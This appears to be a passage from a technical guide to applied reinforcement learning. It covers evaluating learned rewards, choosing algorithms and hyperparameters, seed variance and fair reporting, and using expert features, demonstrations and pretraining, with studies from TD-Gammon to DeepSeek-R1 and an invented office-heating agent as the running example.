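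In the other test, the language model Gemini 3 labelled the pairs after reading a description of the goals. This avoids the overlap and is closer to practical use. On one insulin reward, EARS scored 0.85, while a reward that the model wrote directly from the same description scored 0.27. On one traffic reward, EARS scored near zero and the direct method again scored 0.27. Each figure averages three runs, which sometimes differed widely.

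No person labelled a pair in either test, and another language model wrote the descriptions of the goals from the ground-truth reward. It is therefore unknown whether a doctor or a building operator can give sensible answers about invented totals, some of which describe impossible situations, such as a day with the boiler at full power and every room freezing. Labelling 2,000 pairs would also take a person nearly 17 hours, assuming 30 seconds a pair.

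The researchers trained no agents on the learned rewards either, because training in these simulators takes a lot of computation. A reward can rank 500 recorded trajectories correctly and still give its highest return to behaviour that appears in none of them.

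## Choosing the algorithm and its parameters

An agent exploits a loophole in its reward only if it finds the loophole during training, which depends partly on how it learns. The team has to decide where the agent gets its experience, what it learns from that experience, which neural network stores the result, and how to set the hyperparameters. All of these decisions draw on the same budget of time and computing power.

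### Where the agent learns

Learning from records of an existing controller avoids leaving people in cold rooms while the agent experiments. Three heating seasons of 180 days, with 96 decisions a day, would give the hypothetical heating agent 51,840 recorded decisions. But if the old timer always started the boiler at 06:00, the records contain no start at 05:00, and the agent has to estimate the value of one without any examples. It then picks the action with the highest estimate, so it tends to pick actions whose value it has overestimated. Records are most useful when mistakes are dangerous and the old controller behaved in varied ways.

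A simulator suits tasks that people understand well enough to program. Taylor points out that the team must also balance speed against realism. An office simulated as one heated box might run through a winter in seconds, while one with every room and window might take hours. But an agent trained in the box may rely on all rooms warming evenly, which real rooms don't do.

Learning on the real system avoids modelling errors, but the agent's early mistakes have real consequences. This approach suits tasks where decisions are frequent and mistakes do little harm, such as ordering the articles on a web page. A team can also combine the options, for instance by starting from recorded data, training in a simulator and then making small adjustments on the real system.

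### Values, a policy or a model

Many algorithms learn the value of each action. *A deep reinforcement learning account of competition and integration*, a study of spatial navigation, gives the update rule of Q-learning:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The bracket is the latest step's estimate minus the old estimate, and η is the learning rate. If the old estimate is −5, the latest step's estimate is −2 and η is 0.1, the new estimate is −4.7. The rule needs only the state, action, reward and next state, so the agent can learn from old experience, even if another controller produced it. That makes value learning attractive when experience is hard to collect. Value learning is simplest with a few separate actions, because the agent has to find the best one at every step. DDPG handles continuous actions by training a second network to choose them.

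Other algorithms adjust the policy directly. The simplest, REINFORCE, raises the probability of every action in a trajectory in proportion to the trajectory's return. This works with continuous actions, but the agent needs fresh trajectories after each update, and a lucky trajectory can change the policy too much. PPO limits the change. If an action had a probability of 0.20 and the clipping threshold is 0.2, raising the probability above 0.24 in that round does not improve PPO's objective.

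A third family of algorithms learns a model of the environment, which predicts the next state and reward, and uses it to plan or to generate simulated practice. This suits tasks where experience is hard to collect and the dynamics are regular, and controlling room temperature is a reasonable candidate. However, the model's errors accumulate. A model that predicts 0.1 degrees too high at every step can be 1.2 degrees off after three hours.

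Features of the task can favour one algorithm over another. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues compared four algorithms on simulated bodies. On HalfCheetah, which rarely gets into a position it can't recover from, DDPG averaged 5,037 and PPO 3,043, though the 95% intervals overlapped. On Hopper, which falls easily, DDPG averaged 1,632 and PPO 2,715, and the intervals did not overlap. Henderson and colleagues suggest that DDPG's random exploratory actions make an unstable body fall, so the algorithm struggles to learn good value estimates.

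PPO's limits on policy updates are less useful when the policy is already competent. *REINFORCE-ING Chemical Language Models for Drug Discovery* argues that REINFORCE suits models that have already learned to write molecules and receive a single reward for each finished molecule. REINFORCE also takes less compute and needs less tuning than PPO.

Sometimes a simple method is enough. *A digital twin-based comparative reinforcement learning framework for personalized behavioral recommendation* tested several methods in one simulator. Bandits, which ignore how an action affects later situations, earned competitive short-term rewards, as did methods that store values in a table. A deep Q-network was more robust when the simulated population was larger and more varied.

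The heating agent could use a table too. With 30 indoor temperatures, 40 outdoor temperatures, 96 times of day and 3 actions, the table would have 345,600 entries. A simulator could fill it, but a real building would need almost ten years to visit each entry once at 35,040 decisions a year. A neural network needs less experience because it generalises between similar temperatures.

### The network

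The effect of network size depends on the algorithm. When Henderson and colleagues trained PPO on the Hopper, a policy network with two layers of 64 units scored 2,790, and one with layers of 400 and 300 units scored 61. The larger network's updates changed the policy about 33 times as much, so it probably needed a lower learning rate or tighter clipping. DDPG did better on HalfCheetah with the larger policy network, scoring 5,579 against 4,198 with the smaller one.

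The policy network's starting weights also affect performance. Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020), in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, found that smaller starting weights in the last layer raised performance on the Humanoid task by 66%. These smaller weights make the untrained agent act almost the same way whatever it observes. They recommend making them 100 times smaller than usual, a detail that papers rarely mention.

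### Learning rate, exploration and batch size

Three hyperparameters come up with almost every algorithm. A bad value often leaves a recognisable trace in the learning curve.

| Setting | What it controls | Sign that it is too low | Sign that it is too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | How far each update moves the estimates or the policy | Reward is still creeping up when training ends | Reward swings wildly, or rises and then collapses |
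| Exploration | How often the agent tries something other than its current favourite | Reward levels off early, often at different heights for different seeds | Reward stays low in training but improves when exploration is switched off |
| Batch size | How many samples the agent averages for each update | The curve is jagged | The curve is smooth but rises slowly for the experience used |

These are only clues. A missing observation also makes the reward level off early, though usually at a similar height for every seed.

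If an agent keeps its value estimates in a table and uses a learning rate of 0.001, 1,000 updates move an estimate about 63% of the way to a fixed target (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). In a neural network, the learning rate scales the change in the weights, so each update also moves the estimates for other states. This is why a high rate can destroy what the agent has already learned. A rate of 0.0003 worked on all five simulated bodies that Andrychowicz and colleagues studied. For a language model with 14 billion parameters, *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends 0.0000005 to 0.000001 and warns that small models collapse at 0.00001.

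The simplest form of exploration is to act at random with probability ε and take the best-known action otherwise. Suppose the heating agent leaves the boiler off all night but ought to try an hour of high heating before 08:00. To do this, it must randomly choose "high" from three possible actions four times in a row. With ε = 0.1, this happens on one morning in 30⁴ = 810,000. With ε = 1, it happens on one morning in 81, but the agent never uses what it has learned. Designers therefore often start with a high ε and lower it during training.

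*Enhanced exploration in reinforcement learning* explains that an agent that explores too little can get stuck with a poor strategy. The learning curve may not show this. Henderson and colleagues describe a simulated swimmer that can earn a reward of about 130 by curling up and flailing. Its curve rises and levels off as if training had succeeded, so they advise researchers to publish videos of the behaviour alongside the curves.

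For a language model, exploration depends largely on the sampling temperature, which controls how often the model picks less likely words. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.7 reduced the scores of both models tested, as did raising the batch size from 96 to 768. Some of these comparisons are weak evidence because they rest on single runs.

Each update averages over a batch of samples, and its noise falls with the square root of the batch size. Quadrupling the batch halves the noise, but the agent then makes only a quarter as many updates from the same experience. A larger batch usually needs a higher learning rate to compensate, so testing the two settings separately can give misleading results.

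### The cost of a search

The time needed to try every combination grows quickly. Five hyperparameters with four values each give 4⁵ = 1,024 settings, and running each setting with five seeds makes 5,120 runs. The search takes 2,560 hours in a simulator at half an hour per run, or about 26 hours on 100 machines. The same search in a real building, at a month per run, would take about 427 years.

Random search tries a fixed number of combinations drawn at random. The chance that at least one of 16 draws is among the best 5% of all combinations is 1 − 0.95¹⁶ ≈ 56%, and with 64 draws it is 96%. Running each of the 64 combinations with five seeds takes 160 hours in the simulator, but would still take almost 27 years in the building.

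Stopping bad runs early saves more. A search could train 64 settings for a sixteenth of the full time, retrain the best 16 from scratch for a quarter of the full time, and then train the best four in full. This takes as much training as 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 full runs per seed, instead of 64. It works only if the settings that do well early also tend to do well after full training.

Taylor advises counting tuning in the total time before a system can be used. For the heating agent, this means tuning in a simulator and trying only one or two settings in the building. The simulator's budget therefore limits how well anyone can tune the agent.

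### Seeds, code and tuning from 2017 to 2023

To show how much chance affects results, Henderson and colleagues trained the TRPO algorithm on HalfCheetah ten times, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five, and the average learning curves differed so much that a statistical test gave p = 0.0016. This shows that five runs can mislead, but there are 126 ways to split the runs like this, and the experiment doesn't show how many would give such a large difference. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every deep reinforcement learning paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed, including their own, used five seeds or fewer.

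By a standard approximation, a researcher comparing two algorithms needs to run each with about 16 seeds to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the standard deviation between seeds. Detecting a difference half that size takes about 63 seeds per algorithm.

The choice of implementation also affects results. Henderson and colleagues ran three published implementations of TRPO with the same network and hyperparameters. The implementations scored 1,939, 834 and 205 on HalfCheetah, but the one with the lowest score there had the highest on Hopper. A researcher who picks a weak implementation as the baseline can therefore unintentionally make a new algorithm look good.

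Andrychowicz and colleagues tried to separate the effects of such details from those of the algorithms. They put more than 50 design choices into one program and trained over 250,000 agents on five simulated bodies. When they drew every choice at random, almost none of the agents learned, because a single bad value can ruin a run. So they divided the choices into eight groups and varied one group at a time, keeping the rest at settings known to work. They trained each configuration with three seeds and took the median score.

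PPO's policy update performed best on four of the five bodies and close to best on the fifth. The discount factor was among the most important settings, and scaling the observations to a standard range was crucial on every body except the Hopper. The effect of other choices varied by body. Scaling the value estimates, for example, was crucial on HalfCheetah and Humanoid but made results worse on Walker2D. The score measured the average reward during training, so it favoured fast learning over slower learning that reaches a higher final reward. All the tests also started from a configuration close to PPO's defaults, so they are more useful for tuning PPO than for comparing it fairly with other algorithms.

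In *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023) varied 7 to 11 hyperparameters for each of three algorithms, with five seeds per setting. Almost all of them mattered, as the worst value performed within one standard deviation of the best in only 7 of 126 cases. One or two hyperparameters had much more effect than the rest in each environment, but these differed between environments, so a team can't know in advance which to tune. Performance changed fairly smoothly as values moved away from the best ones, which makes automated search feasible.

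They then compared search programs with hand tuning. The researchers who developed IDAAC, an algorithm for the video games in the Procgen benchmark, had used 810 runs to tune it by hand. The program DEHB, which stops testing poor settings early, had budgets of 16 and 64 runs. Its average rank over three games was 1.7 with the small budget, against 2 for the hand-tuned settings, and 1.0 against 1.3 with the large one. If a "run" covers all five tuning seeds, the large budget amounts to 320 training runs, still well below 810. The comparison covers only three games and three repetitions of each search, so it is stronger evidence that automated search can match hand tuning with fewer runs than that it can outperform it.

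The worst failure was that settings tuned on one random seed did much worse on new seeds. When DEHB tuned PPO on the Acrobot task with one seed, the chosen setting scored 71, where lower is better, but averaged 341 on new seeds. The setting chosen by random search scored 78 on the tuning seed and averaged 137 on new ones. Tuning with three seeds lowered random search's average on new seeds to 99 but did not help DEHB.

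Part of such a gap comes from picking the best of many noisy results, as with LIMEN's design for the robot arm. Suppose 20 settings are equally good and scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 10. The winner will look about 19 points better than it is with one seed per setting, and about 8 points better with five. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adds that reinforcement learning has no method as general as cross-validation, which supervised learning uses to test each setting on data held back from training.

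The problem persists in *From Evaluation to Optimisation* (2026), which trained a language model to classify security flaws in Python code and chose both the hyperparameters and the stopping point by their scores on the test benchmark. The paper acknowledges this and recommends a separate validation set, but its final score is still likely to be too optimistic.

### Settings for language models

For large language models, even a few full runs take a lot of computing time. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 graphics-processor hours to study such settings, mostly with an 8-billion-parameter model solving mathematical problems. Their longer comparison runs took 16,000 hours each, so the total was enough for about 25 of them. At that length, the 5,120-run grid would have taken about 82 million hours.

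They therefore fitted a curve to the early part of a run and extrapolated it:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)ᴮ)

R is the success rate after an amount of computing C, R₀ is the starting rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the computing needed for half the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. For example, two hypothetical methods both start at 0.1 with B = 1. The first has a ceiling of 0.5 and reaches half its gain after 1,000 hours, while the second has a ceiling of 0.6 and takes 3,000 hours. The first leads 0.30 to 0.225 after 1,000 hours, but the second leads 0.52 to 0.48 after 16,000. A search that discards the weaker method after 1,000 hours would therefore drop the one that performs better with more computing.

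In the experiments, the type of loss function, the batch size and the numerical precision all shifted the ceiling. Calculating the model's final layer with 32-bit numbers raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Normalising the rewards and ordering the training problems mainly changed how fast the model approached the ceiling. Khatri and colleagues tested their predictions on a run of 100,000 hours, where a curve fitted to the first half closely matched the second. They had no comparable run for most of the alternatives, so those ceilings are projections.

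Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, studied how batch size and learning rate interact. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 4,853 mathematical problems, with eight answers to each problem in a batch. When they increased the batch, they raised the learning rate with its square root:

η(B) = η₀ √(B / B₀)

Here B is the batch size. With this rule, batches of 64 to 1,024 problems gave nearly the same learning curves for the same number of answers, but the curves for 2,048 and 4,096 differed from the rest. When the researchers doubled the batch from 128 to 256 problems without changing the learning rate, the model needed 67% more answers to reach the same score. Larger batches use the hardware more efficiently, but generation and training did not speed up by the 67% needed to offset the extra answers. With the learning rate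 retuned, larger batches cut training time by up to 29%.

A parameter value that works well for one algorithm can be useless for another. The usual clipping threshold for GRPO, which scores each answer against others to the same prompt, is about 0.2. GSPO, a close relative that clips whole answers instead of single words, needs about 0.0003, and *What Broke & Why* reports that GSPO's calculations fail immediately at GRPO's value. The paper also advises changing one setting per run. This makes a fault easier to trace, but it can also make a useful change look harmful, as happened when Li and colleagues doubled the batch size.

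### How far automation goes

Search programs replace the person who adjusts settings by hand. Some, such as population-based training, train several agents at once, copy the better ones and change their settings during training. In principle, this finds a schedule of changing settings rather than a single fixed set. In Eimer and colleagues' larger searches, however, one such program usually changed the settings no more than once during training.

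A person still chooses the hyperparameters to search, their ranges, the search budget and the measure of success. Refaei Afshar and colleagues also describe programs that choose among algorithms, but these usually choose from a list that people drew up.

A more ambitious approach has a program discover the learning rule itself. An early paper, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, searched for a rule that determines both what an agent predicts and how it learns from its predictions. In a post about the 2021 paper *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Google Research criticised the learned rules of that period as opaque and specific to the tasks they were learned on.

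The project page *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), which accompanies an article in *Nature*, describes a rule that transfers much better. A neural network called the meta-network replaces the equation that tells an agent how to update. It starts with random weights, so the agents learn badly at first. A large population of agents uses it, each in its own environment. The program measures how well the agents perform, calculates how changing the meta-network would have improved their performance, and adjusts it. The agents also make predictions whose meaning nobody fixes beforehand, and some of these turned out to anticipate large rewards.

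Oh and colleagues discovered the first version of their learning rule on 57 Atari games and tested it on two other collections, ProcGen and DMLab-30. They then added both collections to the training set and tested the new version on three further games, Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. They report that the rule beat the best existing algorithms or was competitive with them, and that it improved as they added training environments.

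The discovered rule replaces an equation in the learning algorithm, but the researchers still made many other decisions. They chose the training environments, whose states, actions and rewards other people had designed. They decided what information the meta-network receives, that it outputs targets for a policy and a set of predictions, and that the agents' performance guides its training. They also wrote the method that adjusts the meta-network and picked the tests.

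The rule is also a neural network, so an engineer can't read it to find out why a boiler controller failed to learn. Games differ greatly from office heating, so a team that wants to use the rule there would have to test it against PPO. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) compare this way of discovering algorithms with others, including language models that propose algorithms as code. They note that such comparisons had been severely lacking.

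### A protocol for fair tuning and reporting

Most of the following steps come from Eimer and colleagues, and the advice on code and reporting draws on Henderson and colleagues. The heating examples are invented.

1. Fix the measure of success before tuning, and keep it separate from any reward tuned to help one algorithm.
2. Divide the environments and seeds into a tuning set and a test set. The heating team might tune on the weather of five past winters and test on three others.
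3. List every hyperparameter likely to matter, with a range for each.
4. Choose a search method and a budget, and give the existing method the same budget. If the agent gets 64 trials, the old timer should get 64 trials of different start times.
5. Run the search with several tuning seeds, then freeze the best setting.
6. Run the frozen setting on the test set with new seeds. Use the spread between the tuning seeds to estimate how many runs the comparison needs.
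7. Report all the test runs, including failures, with an average and an interval. Describe or show what the agent does as well as what it scores.
8. Publish the code, the final settings, the ranges searched, the budget, and the tuning and test seeds. If a setting came from an earlier paper, say how its authors tuned it.

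## Supplying knowledge before training: features, demonstrations and pretraining

An untrained agent starts by acting more or less at random, however well a team tunes its algorithm. In *Improving Reinforcement Learning with Human Assistance*, Taylor, Nissen and colleagues (2021) point out that OpenAI Five used 180 years of simulated play for every day of training to learn the video game Dota 2. They would rather let agents draw on the existing knowledge of people and programs, and write that "cheating should be encouraged". In one of Taylor's earlier experiments, three minutes of human guidance saved an agent seven hours of learning in simulated soccer.

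Before the first trial, a designer can tell the agent which states are alike, give it recordings of someone doing the task, or start from a network already trained on other data.

### Which states are alike

Suppose the hypothetical heating agent keeps its value estimates in a table, and the engineer rounds the readings to 20 indoor and 5 outdoor temperatures. With 96 times of day, there are 20 × 5 × 96 = 9,600 states, and with three actions per state the table has 28,800 entries. At 96 decisions a day, the agent needs at least 300 days to try every action once in every state.

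The engineer knows that the clock matters mainly because it shows how soon people will arrive. Replacing the 96 times with 8 bins of time until arrival leaves 20 × 8 × 5 = 800 states and 2,400 values, which the agent could cover in 25 days. Treating several states as one is called state abstraction. It also helps the agent generalise. If the office opens two hours late one day, the agent can use what it learned on ordinary days, because "two hours before arrival" now means 08:00 instead of 06:00.

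Now suppose the building switches to electric heating, with a price that changes by the hour. One bin covers the time from 05:00 to 07:00, and the price triples at 06:00. Fifteen minutes of heating costs 2 units before 06:00 and 6 units afterwards, and either way it prevents discomfort worth 3 units. The best plan is to heat during the first hour and stop in the second. But the agent has a single entry for heating in this bin. If it tries heating equally often in both hours, it learns an average cost of 4 units, so it leaves the heating off for both hours. More training doesn't help, because the table can't store a separate value for each hour.

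The engineer removed the agent's clock, which caused the same problem a missing sensor would. Adding a feature with three price levels would fix the fault and bring the table to 7,200 values, still a quarter of the original size.

### Backgammon with and without expert features

Features can also supplement the raw observations. Gerald Tesauro did this with TD-Gammon, a program that learned backgammon by playing against itself. Its neural network estimated the chance of winning from each position, chose the moves for both sides, and adjusted its estimates towards later estimates and finally the result of the game. At first the network received only the number of pieces at each location. Tesauro later added features he had designed for Neurogammon, an older program trained on expert games. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) gives the strength of a blockade and the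 probability of being hit as examples of such features.

Tesauro tested the networks against Gammontool, a commercial program that beginners beat about 40% of the time and experts about 75%. An untrained network won about 1% of its games. The table gives the win rates from his paper *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*.

| Input | Learned from expert choices | Learned from self-play |
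|---|---|---|
| Raw board | 59.4% | 66.2% |
| Raw board and expert features | 65% (Neurogammon) | 73% |

In both columns, the programs with expert features did better, by 5.6 and 6.8 points. Some of the self-play gain probably came from a larger network and longer training, both of which Tesauro found improved play. The best network with features had 80 hidden units and trained for more than 300,000 games, while the best one without them had 40 hidden units and trained for 200,000. Tesauro doesn't report a raw-board network with 80 hidden units.

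The raw-board network also learned some features on its own. One of its hidden units responded to who was ahead in the race, and another to the chances of an attack. Expert features therefore gave the network a head start on knowledge it could partly learn alone, and they didn't prevent it from learning anything else because it still received the whole board. Every later version of TD-Gammon kept the expert features. Version 2.1, which also searched ahead, lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point.

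### What people can encode in 45 minutes

Tesauro had already built one backgammon program before he added features to the next. In *Leveraging Human Knowledge in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Rosenfeld, Taylor and Kraus tested what people with less experience and much less time could do. They recruited 16 AI graduate students who knew reinforcement learning from courses. The task was a simple soccer game on an 8 × 8 grid, with about 41,000 state-action pairs.

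Each student worked on the problem twice, a week apart, with 45 minutes each time. In one session, the student wrote an abstraction that merged states. In the other, the student wrote a similarity function σ, which gives two state-action pairs a number between 0 and 1 according to how close their returns should be. After each step, the agent updates the pair it has just tried and also every pair that resembles it:

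Q(s̃, ã) ← Q(s̃, ã) + ησδ

Here η is the learning rate and δ is the error in the estimate for the pair the agent tried. Suppose the heating agent finds that its estimate for high heating at 18 degrees was 3 units too low. With η = 0.1, it raises that estimate by 0.3. If the engineer gave high heating at 19 degrees a similarity of 0.5, the estimate for 19 degrees rises by 0.15. The agent keeps a separate entry for each temperature, so the two estimates can still diverge with later experience.

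The students' agents trained for 1,000 games against a fixed opponent.

| | Plain Q-learning | With similarities | With abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average win rate during training | 60.8% | 68.2% | 42.7% |
| Win rate after training | 72.5% | 74.5% | 47.7% |
| Students who beat plain Q-learning during training | – | 12 of 16 | 3 of 16 |
| Students who matched or beat it after training | – | 13 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

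All 16 students built a better agent with similarities than with abstraction. The students could test their designs at any time and compare them with plain Q-learning, so those with a poor abstraction could see that it was poor, but they apparently couldn't fix it in the time they had. A bad similarity function did less harm. The four students whose functions slowed learning still ended with an average win rate of 61.5%.

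The successful functions were simple. Eight students treated positions as similar if one could be reached from the other by shifting players across the grid, and seven mirrored the field along its middle. Two tried more strategic ideas, such as treating all moves towards the opponent as similar when defending, but neither helped.

The similarities mostly made learning faster, since after training they added only 2 points. Both methods had the same time limit, and too few people answered the workload questionnaire to show a difference in effort. An expert who built both kinds of agent for the same game needed less than 30 minutes. The extra updates doubled computing time, but only from 0.03 to 0.06 seconds per 1,000 games.

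The soccer table was also small enough for plain Q-learning to fill, so abstraction offered little benefit. In a version of the Mario video game from the same study, the table would have had more than 100 billion entries even after other researchers had simplified the states. Merging states is hard to avoid at that size, and the expert defined similarities on top of the existing abstraction. Similarities are not always the best choice for smaller tasks either. In *Leveraging human knowledge in tabular reinforcement learning*, a larger study by Rosenfeld, Cohen and colleagues (2018) with 51 participants, reward shaping did best on a pursuit game.

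### Behavioural cloning

People who can do a task well but can't say which features matter can record demonstrations instead. The simplest way to use these is behavioural cloning, which is ordinary supervised learning with the recorded states as inputs and the demonstrator's actions as target outputs. It needs no reward function, and the agent doesn't have to act in the environment while it learns.

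A clone can be only as useful as its demonstrator. Cloning the old heating timer would just reproduce its behaviour, so suppose the hypothetical team records a skilled caretaker who sets the heating by hand and keeps the rooms between 19 and 22 degrees. The clone picks the caretaker's action 99% of the time in situations like the recorded ones. One cold morning it leaves the heating off, and the temperature falls to 17 degrees. The caretaker never let that happen, so the recordings don't show what to do next. The clone is now more likely to make another mistake, which would take it even further from the recorded situations.

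To see how fast this adds up, let ε be the chance of a mistake at each step, and assume the worst case, in which every action after the first mistake is also wrong. By step t, the clone has gone wrong with probability 1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ. The expected number of wrong actions in an episode of T steps is

Σ [1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ], summed from t = 1 to T

With ε = 0.01 and 96 steps in a day, this comes to about 35 wrong actions. If the clone recovered immediately from each mistake, it would take about one wrong action a day. When ε is small, the sum is close to εT²/2, so an episode twice as long has about four times as many wrong actions.

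In the late 1980s, researchers trained a network called ALVINN to steer a van from recordings of human drivers. They noticed that good drivers rarely stray from the middle of the road, so the network had no examples of how to get back. One remedy is to have an expert label the states the agent itself reaches, but the expert must then be available during training.

A learner can perform badly even when it copies correctly. Tesauro's expert-trained networks adopted the experts' blocking style, which often led to complicated positions that the networks couldn't evaluate. The self-play networks tended toward running and tactical play, and learned to handle the resulting positions. Demonstrators may also use information that the agent doesn't have. If the caretaker turned the heating down whenever somebody opened a window, an agent with no window sensor would see the same readings followed by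 different actions.

### Imitation followed by reward

An agent that also receives rewards can correct a bad imitation or improve on a good one. Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017) combined imitation and rewards in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (DQfD). The agent trains first on demonstrations alone, then on a mixture of demonstrations and its own experience.

Training a Q-network on demonstrations with the usual update fails because, as with records of an old controller, the network tends to overestimate actions that nobody tried. DQfD therefore adds an imitation loss for each demonstrated state:

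loss = max over a of [Q(s, a) + m(a)] − Q(s, a_E)

Here a_E is the demonstrator's action. The margin m(a) is 0 for that action and 0.8 for all others. The loss is zero only when the estimated value of the demonstrator's action is at least 0.8 higher than that of any alternative.

Suppose the caretaker chose low heating, and the network's estimates are −3.0 for off, −3.2 for low and −2.9 for high. With the margin added, high heating counts as −2.1, so the loss is −2.1 − (−3.2) = 1.1. Training raises the estimate for low heating and lowers the one for high heating until low heating leads by the margin. The ordinary Q-learning losses keep the estimates consistent with the rewards in the recordings, so the agent can keep learning once it starts to act. DQfD keeps the demonstrations permanently and applies the imitation loss only to them, even after the agent begins generating its own experience.

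Hester and colleagues tested DQfD on 42 Atari games. A person played each game 3 to 12 times, producing 5,574 to 75,472 recorded steps per game. They compared DQfD with a similar algorithm without demonstrations and with pure imitation, averaging four runs of each. During the first million steps, DQfD scored higher in 41 of the 42 games than the algorithm without demonstrations, which needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. Pure imitation did worse than the human player in every game, while DQfD beat the player's best attempt in 14.

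The largest benefit came where rewards were rare. In Pitfall, a game with many penalties and few rewards, no earlier method had achieved a positive score, and DQfD averaged 394 over its best period. How the agent used the demonstrations also mattered, since simpler methods that put them into the agent's memory without an imitation loss did much worse on the two games where they were tested.

They also had to change the reward. Earlier Atari agents had treated every reward above 1 as 1, so in the game Private Eye an agent had no reason to prefer an action worth 25,000 points to one worth 10. The human player did prefer it, so the demonstrations would have shown someone pursuing a different goal from the agent's. Hester and colleagues instead used the natural logarithm of 1 plus the reward, which turns the two rewards into about 10.1 and 2.4.

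### When human data holds an agent back

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that defeated the top Go player Lee Sedol in 2016, also began with imitation, learning to predict expert moves from a collection of 30 million. It then improved by playing against itself. A year later, DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games. It was given the rules of Go and the positions of the stones, and it started by playing at random. It won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee.

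The match doesn't show how much, if at all, the human games had held AlphaGo back, because DeepMind had also changed the network, the search and the training method. A closer comparison used the same network design, trained either on human games or by self-play. The self-play network was worse at predicting experts' moves but better at Go. Tesauro had found much the same 25 years earlier, when his raw-board network trained by self-play won 55% of 10,000 games against the one trained on expert choices.

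Both comparisons are with agents trained only by imitation. They show that such agents are limited to roughly what they can learn by copying experts, as also happened on Atari. They do not show that an agent that starts from human games and then trains for long enough by self-play ends up weaker than one that starts from scratch.

There are still two reasons to expect some harm: an agent that begins with human habits explores mostly around them, and experts can be wrong. Tesauro writes that backgammon players came to reject many beliefs that experts had once held almost unanimously. Robertie thought TD-Gammon had found a few strategies better than those of top human players. A method like DQfD may be slow to find such strategies, because its imitation loss keeps pulling it towards the demonstrator's choice in every recorded state.

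The value of human data depends largely on how easily the agent can replace it with its own experience. Go has exact rules, a clear winner and an opponent that improves at the same rate as the agent, and AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its first three days. The hypothetical heating agent can't gather experience on that scale in a real building, so it is useful for it to learn from the caretaker's habits. The team can reduce the weight of the imitation loss once the agent heats the building at least as well as the caretaker did.

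### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1

Language models bring far more prior knowledge to reinforcement learning than AlphaGo did. In January 2025, DeepSeek published two models that started from the same pretrained network, DeepSeek-V3-Base. Companies usually begin teaching a model to reason by training it on worked examples, but DeepSeek skipped this step for one of the two, R1-Zero. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), R1-Zero's only rewards came from automatic checks of whether the answer was correct and whether the response had the required format.

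R1-Zero learned to solve hard problems, but its reasoning was difficult to read and switched between languages, chiefly English and Chinese. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains how the company dealt with this in the second model, R1:

1. It collected thousands of examples in which the reasoning reads like a person thinking through a problem in conversation, and trained the base model on them.
2. It applied reinforcement learning with automatic checks, which now included one for keeping to a single language.
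3. It had the model generate many answers, kept the best, mixed them with material on other subjects such as writing, and trained on the result, about 800,000 samples in all.
4. It applied reinforcement learning again, this time adding reward models of human preferences, to make the model more helpful and less harmful.

The curated examples gave R1 a readable style from the start of reinforcement learning, but they seem to have mattered much less for getting answers right. According to a press summary by Nature Asia, R1-Zero scored 77.9% on a mathematics test and R1 scored 79.8%. Even this 1.9-point gap can't be attributed to the examples, since R1 went through three further stages. The language check probably also contributed to readability, though the summary still lists occasional language mixing among R1's faults.

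R1-Zero's starting point was closer to that of the original AlphaGo after its training on human games than to that of AlphaGo Zero, despite the similar name. *A comparative benchmark of DeepSeek-R1 on the USMLE* puts the pretraining data of DeepSeek-V3 at 14.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). If R1 had 5,000 curated examples of 2,000 tokens each, they would amount to less than a millionth of that. R1-Zero used no such examples, but people still selected its training problems, supplied the correct answers and specified the format. DeepSeek showed that a pretrained model can learn to reason better without human examples of reasoning written for that purpose, which is a narrower claim than that a model can learn without human data.

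The pretraining was indispensable because a network with random weights would practically never receive a reward. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it would produce a particular five-token answer about once in 10²⁵ attempts. After pretraining, the model solves some problems some of the time, and reinforcement learning can make those successes more frequent.

### What pretraining leaves for reinforcement learning to do

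The same argument suggests that reinforcement learning might only bring out abilities that the pretrained model already has, because it can hardly strengthen a method that the model doesn't try. If a model uses a certain method of proof in one answer out of a million, a run that samples 640,000 answers has only a 47% chance of producing it even once.

This is hard to test on commercial models, because nobody knows exactly what their pretraining data contained. For *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (December 2025), a group at Carnegie Mellon University therefore built a setting in which they controlled all the training data. They found that a model could apply its reasoning in a different kind of context only if it had seen that context during pretraining, though a small amount of exposure was enough.

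The group also tested mid-training, an additional stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning. With the same total budget, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning did 10.8% better than reinforcement learning alone on the hardest problems outside the training range. The size of the gain may well differ for commercial models, whose training data is less carefully controlled, but the result is evidence against using the whole budget for reinforcement learning.

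For the hypothetical heating agent, this would mean spending some of the computing time on records from other buildings before training in the simulator. The records should include at least a few weeks of severe frost, even if frost that severe is rare at the agent's own building.

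## Teaching the agent while it trains

Demonstrations recorded before training rarely cover the mistakes an agent will make. A person watching the agent learn can respond to each mistake as it happens. According to Retzlaff and colleagues, people in the learning phase judge the agent's actions, advise it on what to do, and rule out some actions. In some systems they can also take over the controls.

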